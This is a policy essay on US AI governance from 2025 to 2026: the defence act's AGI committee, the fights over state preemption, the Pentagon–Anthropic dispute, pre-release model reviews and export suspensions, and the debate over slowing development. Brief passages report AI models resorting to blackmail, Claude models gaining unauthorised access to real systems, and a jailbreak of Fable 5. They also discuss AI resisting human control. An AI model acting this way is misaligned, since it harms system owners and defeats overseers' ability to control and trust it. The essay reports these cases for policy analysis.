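Lawfare notes that the law does not define AGI. It does define "innovation ecosystem", which matters only for deciding whom the Pentagon may invite. Without a definition of AGI, officers asked whether China is pursuing it might give opposite answers, depending on whether they mean a system like today's best models or one that can do nearly any job.

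Thirteen senior officials must sit on the committee, including the second-ranking officer of each service. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Congress required it to be created by 1 April 2026 and to meet at least every three months, so it could meet as few as three times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which will be the best evidence of whether the committee did serious work. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

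This puts AGI in statute, a higher level of adoption than NSM-25 or the Action Plan. But Congress adopted only the belief that AGI might arrive and that the armed forces should be ready. The section refers to "adversaries" without naming China, and it doesn't mention a reward for being first or a lasting lead. Congress created a planning group rather than the programme the USCC had asked for. The committee is to estimate what advanced AI would need in money, staff and infrastructure, but the section doesn't direct the Pentagon to build AGI.

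The section is also a small part of what Congress did on AI that year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up military use of AI. Another provision calls for guidance from the National Security Agency on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, a modest version of the security that Aschenbrenner wanted. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation listed the steering committee among its policy wins. People worried about AI risk could therefore welcome the law as readily as people who wanted to beat China.

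The proposals that drew attention for the fiscal 2027 act concerned how the armed forces use AI. In June 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted to bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. ARI, Beall's AI Policy Network and another group asked for a rule to keep a person involved in autonomous weapons' decisions. These proposals would limit the US military, and supporting them does not require a belief in AGI.

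### The race as an argument against regulation

When Cruz warned against prior approval in May 2025, he was partly criticising SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He said it would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration" (the DMV issues driving licences) and that it was "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses of the California legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down, but not to get the state's approval before releasing them.

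OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly on grounds of national competition. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security made frontier models a matter for the federal government. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The race argument may have added to the pressure on him, but his message did not rely on competition with China.

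In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Darin LaHood asked the witnesses at the China committee whether going without such a moratorium would hold America back. None of the three endorsed the moratorium outright, even though the committee is devoted to competition with China. Beall said that 5,000 pieces of state legislation would slow the country down in its race with China, but he preferred to combine a ban on state rules with federal rules. Clark also wanted a federal law, and said that states should keep the option of acting until there was one. Mahnken wanted more details.

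Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opponents, including Republican governors, had argued mostly about children, artists and states' rights. Senators who had promised that spring to beat China evidently did not think this required overriding their own states.

Supporters tried again that autumn to get a ban into the defence act and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He wrote that America was in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies needed to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on the courts, Congress or states giving in. One week later he signed the defence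 act, with its instructions to prepare for the risks of AGI.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in June 2026. As Transformer describes it, their 269-page draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but would let states regulate how people use the models. In exchange, frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The first draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

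The dispute over the draft had little to do with China. Some safety groups feared losing state laws on child protection, while one supporter argued that the country did not have time to wait for a better bill. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections. OpenAI had changed its position again and now wanted mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, as long as the government could not block a release. This position was between those Altman had taken in 2023 and 2025. By December 2026, Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws.

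### Whether safety rules cost the lead

At the June 2025 hearing, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Clark that safety and speed seemed to him to be "conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right would reduce America's chance of winning. Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars, and that American companies could also sell AI on its safety. Mahnken said "Absolutely" when asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

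Clark's comparison fits a race for market share, where customers' trust decides the winner, better than it fits a race to AGI, which a careless developer could win without any customers. It is also a stronger argument for compulsory rules than Clark made that day, because American carmakers fitted seat belts to every car only after the law required it.

He gave Moran a better answer. He said nobody would want an AI that occasionally resorts to blackmail to design its own successor, so a country that neglects safety in automated research will "lose the race". If developers can't trust a system to do research, they have to check its work, which reduces the speed they hoped to gain. This applies most to the fast progress that makes AGI seem worth racing for.

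Beall also argued that modest rules now might protect speed later, because he expected a serious accident to bring much harsher ones, as he thought had happened with nuclear power. His history is shaky, because the government was already licensing reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but the political prediction is plausible. He added that America could accept some delay if export controls delayed China more, because what mattered was the two countries' relative speed.

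How much a rule costs depends on what it slows down. Suppose America leads by six months, and a rule holds every finished model back for a month of testing. The lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because the company can train its next model during the tests. It may not fall at all if Chinese developers learn largely by copying American models, since they can't copy a model before its release. A rule that made the research itself 10% slower would cost much more:

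0.1 × 12 months = 1.2 months of lead lost each year

6 months ÷ 1.2 months a year = 5 years until the lead is gone

Audits and tests before release would mostly set the United States back only a little in a race with China, and so would most of the requirements in SB 1047. A long pause in training would set it back much more, unless China paused too.

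## 2026: federal control of frontier models and the refusal to slow down

President Trump had promised to leave the AI industry alone, and Congress passed no law regulating frontier models. Yet in the first half of 2026 his administration barred a leading AI company from military contracts, arranged to examine powerful models before their release, and forced two of them off the market for eighteen days. In September, when the heads of three AI companies said development should slow down, Trump refused because of China.

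### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Defense Department, which Trump calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for opposing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He thought mass surveillance was wrong even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He accepted that they might become critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to choose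 and attack targets with no person involved.

Neither side doubted that America had to stay ahead, and an official concerned only with beating China would have had little to object to in Amodei's position. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries, and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

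The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop its limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since a department that depends on a product has more reason to worry about who controls it. On 26 February he refused to drop the limits, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws.

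Anthropic sued over both designations. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of them, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic even after calling it a risk.

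The appeals court upheld the first designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found no retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

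By then the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Officials described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic said its designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, though in November it completed the largest stock market flotation on record.

The race with China explains little of this. A government that expected a lead of a few months in AI to decide which country dominated the century would be unlikely to drop one of its best suppliers over two restrictions that, by Amodei's account, had never hindered its work. Hegseth cared more about controlling the models than about having every good one. An army would have sound reasons to want control of its equipment even if China had no AI.

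### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, which hackers can exploit before anyone repairs them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model, according to *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

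Anthropic and the administration first tried to limit access to Mythos. But Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that experts soon realised other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar models or would have them shortly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, warned that Beijing might be "closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope". If so, restricting access could only delay attackers from getting the same tools, giving banks and power companies time to find and repair flaws in their systems.

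Trump planned a ceremony on 21 May to sign an executive order on this. Technology executives were already travelling there when he called it off, saying he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China and everyone else. Other executives had lobbied him not to sign, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

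He signed it twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published in May. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials whom agencies must consult, and it let the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other partners, down from the draft's 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

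If the best Chinese models are about half a year behind, each of these periods would use up a different share of the American lead in released models:

| Review period | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | About half |
| 30 days (signed order) | About a sixth |
| 14 days (some companies' request) | About a thirteenth |

The race argument may therefore have shortened the review by two months without preventing it. Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft, so the review's length may not have been his main objection.

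The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and then work with officials to choose which trusted partners receive it next. The public gets the model after those partners, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

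President Biden's 2023 order used the amount of computation as its main threshold. The NSA's tests measure a dangerous ability directly, which is closer to what Sam Altman told senators he wanted in 2023. But a company has to ask the government whether it has passed Trump's threshold, whereas it could calculate for itself whether it had passed Biden's.

Trump made participation voluntary and added that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order refers once to America's "global AI dominance" but does not mention China or AGI. Its threshold, like Biden's, identifies models that need attention and is unrelated to winning a race.

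### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, three days after the order. The memorandum sets out how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, as Biden's NSM-25 had done.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep a lead that competitors might end | Secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" |
| AGI, superintelligence, China | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
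| Testing | A civilian office tests new models if companies agree | Defence and intelligence agencies write their own test methods and plan a test range |
| Control of AI in use | Banned uses, and safeguards that officials can waive | Systems must be controllable, suppliers must not be able to disable them, and commanders answer for their use |
| Protecting laboratories | Voluntary help against spies | Voluntary help against spies and against distillation |

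Trump's language is stronger than that of Biden, who had written only of retaining or maintaining a lead. Besides the "decisive and enduring" advantage, Trump twice promises "overmatch", a military term for being so superior that an enemy can't compete on equal terms. A reader who knew Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" could easily think Trump had adopted it.

Trump's instructions suggest a more modest aim of getting better commercial AI to government staff. In the White House's text, he gives agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI, so that they can close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their own staff can use. Soldiers and intelligence analysts evidently had worse models than ordinary subscribers. He also wanted special hiring powers, an AI course for national security staff, and a reserve of outside experts whom agencies could call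 on. These measures would help the government adopt commercial AI faster than its adversaries, but would not get any American laboratory to AGI sooner. Companies also sell much the same models abroad.

The Anthropic dispute shaped the rules on control more than China did. Agencies must make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend, unless the government approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly break the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Commanders need to know that a system will keep behaving the same way. But the supplier is often the first to discover a fault in its model, and under this rule it would have to wait for permission to fix it, which might leave a dangerous model running in combat.

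NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system's behaviour, and steerability as the ability to shape that behaviour towards given objectives. It directs agencies to prioritise research on both. People who worry about AI escaping human control want the same research, though Trump wants it so that the systems can carry out their missions.

Trump also banned "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This doesn't address Amodei's objection, which was to surveillance that is currently legal. Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The classified annex was due the same day.

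Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare saw a more cautious approach than in Trump's first year, pointing to the testing requirements. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change", but asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the government was learning to manage its dependence on technology that it "cannot replicate".

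Horowitz is right that the two presidents wanted similar things from military AI, but the change in testing is larger than it looks. Agencies that test their own systems can use secret information that no civilian office would see, but they will also be judging products they have been ordered to adopt quickly.

### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply immediately, the company switched both models off for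 everyone.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found the method, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

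Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. The company argued that no developer could promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The seriousness of the danger is hard to judge because Anthropic was defending its own product and most of the public explanation of the order comes from the company.

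Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the export controls on 30 June after a review. The next day, Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually and that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations.

Some critics suspected that officials used the order to hurt Anthropic, a company they were already fighting. The suspicion appears in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, and Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation in the Pentagon case makes it plausible. But two weeks after the letter, the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to hold back a model. That suggests officials were worried about what the models could do, even if they were more willing to coerce Anthropic.

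The order was a clumsy way to stay ahead of China because it treated a British engineer at Anthropic the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Delaying a product costs a laboratory sales, but barring its foreign researchers from its best models also slows research on the next one. A long ban would therefore have hurt Anthropic more in a race to AGI than an ordinary review before release.

The order also hurt America in the race for market share that Trump's officials had been promoting. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), published by a risk analysis firm, warned that such restrictions could let Chinese companies win in foreign markets. A bank in Singapore that lost access to its AI model on a Friday evening could reasonably prefer a Chinese model whose weights it can download and keep. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was approving sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China.

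### How a voluntary review became hard to refuse

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. Approval for a general release came on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but told it in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous. He now needed something close to approval from federal officials, although there was no licensing law.

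Think tanks on the left and the right described the result similarly. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, called it licensing that was voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours rapid technological progress, described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It said the Fable ban and the limits on GPT-5.6 had proved an earlier warning correct.

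Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by using export controls, which it already had the legal power to impose. Once it had shown that it could shut down a model in an afternoon, other companies had good reason to accept voluntary requests. A company that agrees has nothing to challenge in court, so judges may never rule on whether the government could have compelled it.

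Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but were still keeping it secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, fears that a president could approve a friendly company's model and delay a rival's. He also accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos. He proposes a law with published rules and court review.

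Axios' *AI+ Government* called these case-by-case decisions a "shadow AI policy". Officials now treated frontier models like advanced weapons technology. They wanted to see the models first, decide who else could have them, and keep foreigners from stealing them, mainly because the models had become good at hacking. In the spring, Trump had hesitated because of the race with China.

The delays reduced the American lead only slightly. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days and OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for 12, each less than a tenth of a six-month lead. A government could accept delays of this length and refuse a year-long slowdown without contradicting itself.

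### The companies ask to slow down

Incidents over the summer raised the concern that models could do damage their developers had not intended, in addition to the existing concern about hackers misusing them. One incident in July involved an OpenAI model. On 30 July Anthropic reported three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Supporters of slower development then circulated a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with a bill to ban superintelligence. Such a ban depends on a definition of superintelligence, and researchers don't agree on one. Regulators would also need to recognise superintelligence before anyone had finished building it. The NSA's tests are easier to apply because they measure what an existing model can do.

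On 12 September Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to expand their AI quickly, said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). It was remarkable for three competitors to agree in public, but each would lose customers by slowing down alone. They needed either an enforceable agreement or a government that would impose one.

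Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not describe any. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen", but three of the people who gave the warnings ran companies on which the US lead depended. He also thought winning would help to deal with the risks.

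Trump's last point is somewhat persuasive if the main danger is what China would do with powerful AI, because America can't regulate Chinese laboratories. It is much less persuasive as a response to the danger Amodei described, because leading the race doesn't make a model easier to control if its developers don't understand it.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead partly to give America time for safety, but when Amodei asked to use some of that time, Trump cited the lead as his reason for refusing. By that reasoning the country can never slow down, because it will always be either trying to stay ahead or trying to catch up.

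He was right that a long slowdown by one side would be expensive. Suppose that American laboratories worked at half their normal speed while Chinese ones carried on as before:

0.5 × 12 months = 6 months of lead lost in a year

If American developers worked at half speed, a six-month lead would be gone after a year, but it would shrink by only one month after two months. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. Trump's argument is a reason to avoid a year-long slowdown, but not a short pause to fix a known problem. Neither he nor the companies had said in public how long a slowdown they were discussing.

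### Congress and the talks with China

House leaders divided along similar lines. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but not if they meant losing America's edge over China, which he called a matter of national security. He proposed "one big meeting" with industry leaders and told people not to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development. ABC11 reported that neither man gave concrete steps. The Center for American Progress had already cited two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at legislation.

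If America and China slowed down together, America would not have to give up its lead. Cooperation would probably be hard, because neither government could easily check what the other was running in its data centres. But Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusion as he had, and said it "should be easy to cooperate".

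Trump had taken technology executives to his summit with Xi Jinping in May, where the two presidents told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI. Xi was due to visit the United States later in September, and AI was likely to come up again. The two countries would need such a channel to agree on limits or on ways to check them, although the channel alone doesn't slow either country down. The May decision also shows that Trump could describe AI as a contest with one winner and still discuss its dangers with China.

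### Control without restraint

The Trump administration was thus willing to restrict AI companies but objected when the companies asked for restraint. In May, Vice President JD Vance had said that the president wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries in the world" and also to protect people, and that officials were trying to balance safety against innovation.

The Trump administration used the race argument more to reject restraint than to justify federal control. Trump gave it as his reason for calling off the May order and again for rejecting a slowdown in September. The administration justified the measures that increased federal power mostly on other grounds. It cited hacking for the June order and the action against Fable 5, and military command in the dispute with Anthropic. NSPM-11 is a partial exception because it justifies faster adoption, and the rules that go with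 it, by the need for a lasting advantage over adversaries.

Trump also applied the argument unevenly. If any delay threatens the lead over China, then so did shutting down Fable 5 and removing Claude from classified work. Officials may have seen hacking as a present danger and loss of control as a distant one, or they may have minded delays less when they chose them. The Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions fit both explanations, but Trump's remark about "things that won't happen" better supports the first, since it suggests that he didn't believe in the danger that worried Amodei.

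### The November elections and the position in December

AI was a larger issue in the November elections than in any previous election, though voters heard more about electricity bills, jobs and children than about superintelligence. Barack Obama had advised Democrats to campaign on safety, children and jobs. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

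Transformer judged after the vote that AI had decided few races outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The House will be controlled by a party whose leader asked in September for a slower pace. The new majority will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, which gives it a way to obtain the secret framework for frontier models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

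At the beginning of December, no federal law limited the pace of development or banned superintelligence. The companies had not visibly slowed down either. On 9 November, two months after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored above every earlier model on its index of AI capabilities. Trump can veto any slowdown the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so it would need the votes of many Republicans who share his worry about China.

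## How much came from AI safety arguments

People who feared superintelligence wrote about it for years before any senator asked about it. Critics, and some of the writers themselves, have since concluded that the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and advocates who worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI) taught Washington to race. The charge is hard to judge as a whole, because the community's writing contains at least five separate ideas, and officials could accept any of them without the rest:

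- AGI may be near.
- Progress may become explosive once AI does AI research.
- Whoever gets there first may dominate.
- Compute is the point where governments can control AI.
- Humans may lose control of what they build.

The link between an idea and an official text is documented if records or named witnesses show that people from the safety community brought the idea to the officials who acted on it. The link is plausible if people from that community had access to those officials and the text fits the idea, but something else could explain the text. It is unsupported if the only evidence is that the text resembles the idea.

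### Where the five ideas came from

White House officials knew the arguments about explosive AI progress and loss of control by 2016, two years after Bostrom's book on superintelligence came out. That October, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, and the fear that people could not control the result. Officials thought general AI was at least decades away and concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

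Both ideas are older than the safety community. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might take control, and the statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good wrote that a machine able to start one would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Safety writers later explained why such a machine might not be docile. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, among others, for the view that power and resources help an AI with almost any goal. A system could therefore resist control without being hostile to people.

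The government's concern about losing control of AI has a documented link to AI safety arguments. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell raised the risk with senators in person in July 2023. RAND staff sent the White House drafts for the executive order that Biden signed that October, and the order listed evading human control among the dangers of powerful models. Officials have continued to treat this risk as a reason for tests, research and plans to override AI, but they have not adopted many safety writers' conclusion that development should go no faster than safety work.

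The idea of explosive AI progress plausibly entered policy through AI safety arguments, but the evidence is limited. The clause in NSM-25 on testing for automated AI research reflects a worry that few people outside the safety community and the leading laboratories had at the time. But no public record shows who wrote the clause, and Biden adopted only the idea that such progress could be dangerous, not the idea that it could produce a runaway lead.

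Safety writers disagreed about how soon AGI would come. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In a 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. If officials consulted this literature while designing the 2022 chip controls, they would have found no consensus that AGI was a few years off. Starting in 2023, Congress heard shorter forecasts, mostly from scientists and company heads, and four senators responded by asking committees to estimate how likely AGI was. Two of President Trump's AI advisers later denied that AGI was near.

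The idea that the first to reach AGI may dominate matters most to the accusation and is the hardest to trace. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Bostrom did not raise decisive strategic advantage in the context of great-power competition. That is a little too strong, since Bostrom's book discusses America's nuclear monopoly after 1945, but he was mainly interested in competition between projects. Other people added the idea of a rivalry between countries, and some of them had nothing to do with AI safety. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Americans quoted him for years. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that the country fastest to integrate new technology into warfare "wins".

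The words officials use are little help in tracing the idea. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who want to race typically avoid Bostrom's term, so an official could share Bostrom's belief without using the term. Trump could have written of a "decisive and enduring" advantage in NSPM-11 without having heard of Bostrom, because soldiers have long used such language about other weapons.

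The influence of AI safety arguments is much better documented for compute. Triolo traces the idea of chips as a chokepoint to people working on alignment, which means making AI do what its developers intend. He singles out a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. CSET researchers then published the case for controlling chip exports to China, joined the Biden administration and helped to impose the controls. The controls also had roots outside the safety community. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers that officials linked to nuclear weapons work.

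Officials also changed their reason for limiting compute. By Triolo's account, the original aim was to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but the focus shifted to China in 2021 and 2022. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains the controls by military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its commercial and military technology, which would be a concern even if AGI were impossible. Chinese resellers had passed chips to the military despite earlier limits, so Washington cut off the whole country's access to the chips.

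| Idea | Early clear statement | Likely carriers | First official text to act on it | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI may be near | Bostrom, 1998 | Scientists and company heads | Four senators' AI roadmap, May 2024, as a question to study | Plausible |
| Progress may become explosive | Good, 1965 | Safety researchers, RAND | NSM-25, October 2024, as a danger to test for | Plausible |
| The first may dominate | Bostrom, 2014 | Aschenbrenner, company heads | USCC report, November 2024, in part | Plausible for the USCC, unsupported for NSPM-11 |
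| Compute is the point of control | Brundage, Avin, Clark and others, 2018 | CSET and its former staff | Chip controls, October 2022 | Documented |
| Humans may lose control | Turing, 1951 | Bengio, Russell, RAND | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Documented |

The case for racing to AGI holds only if AGI is near, progress becomes explosive, and whoever builds it first dominates. Of the safety community's ideas, officials acted mainly on those about compute and loss of control. The community's influence is therefore clearest on chip controls and model testing, and weakest on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

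### Rivalry, lobbying and the models themselves

Governments have competed over AI without prompting from safety writers. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. Supporters of the programme, which failed, needed to believe only that computers would matter in war and that a rival was good at making them, not that superintelligence was coming. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the literature on the present rivalry, likewise attributes the framing largely to officials and pundits who see AI as a key to national security.

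The fullest case that the idea came from company lobbying is *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and three co-authors. One of the co-authors edits Transformer, which published a companion article. The paper traces the China argument from 2017 onwards and compares what companies said about China with what they wanted and what the government did.

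In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese.

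This is strong evidence about who benefited, but weaker evidence that the argument changed decisions, because companies on opposite sides used it. Nvidia cited competition with China to defend selling chips there, while Anthropic cited it to argue for stopping the sales. Biden restricted these sales, and Trump allowed some of them. The shared argument can't explain which side won, though it may explain why neither side questioned the race.

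The paper also doesn't acquit the safety community, since Transformer's article counts CSET and RAND among the likely influences on Biden.

Company lobbying and safety arguments are hard to separate because fear of AI helped create some of the companies. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he wanted democracies to win it. He was worried about safety in both years, so that worry alone can't explain the change. Between those years, he had begun running Anthropic and AI had become far more capable.

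Anthropic now presents keeping the lead in AI and engaging China on safety as a single aim. In its scenarios for 2028, China is most likely to engage if America and its allies have kept their lead.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book, Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether the United States and China are racing. He finds it plausible that AI could give a leader a lasting advantage, but argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China's approach to AI does not match the American description of it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could persuade China to start racing.

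He also expects some people to want their country to win the race to AGI because they think it would bring a lasting advantage over every other country. Others will think that advantage is a fantasy but support many of the same measures to stay ahead in an ordinary strategic technology. A vote for chip controls or data centres is therefore weak evidence of what the voter believes, which makes it harder to assign causes. Amadori and colleagues quote his worry that such disagreement is unstable. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had held vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do.

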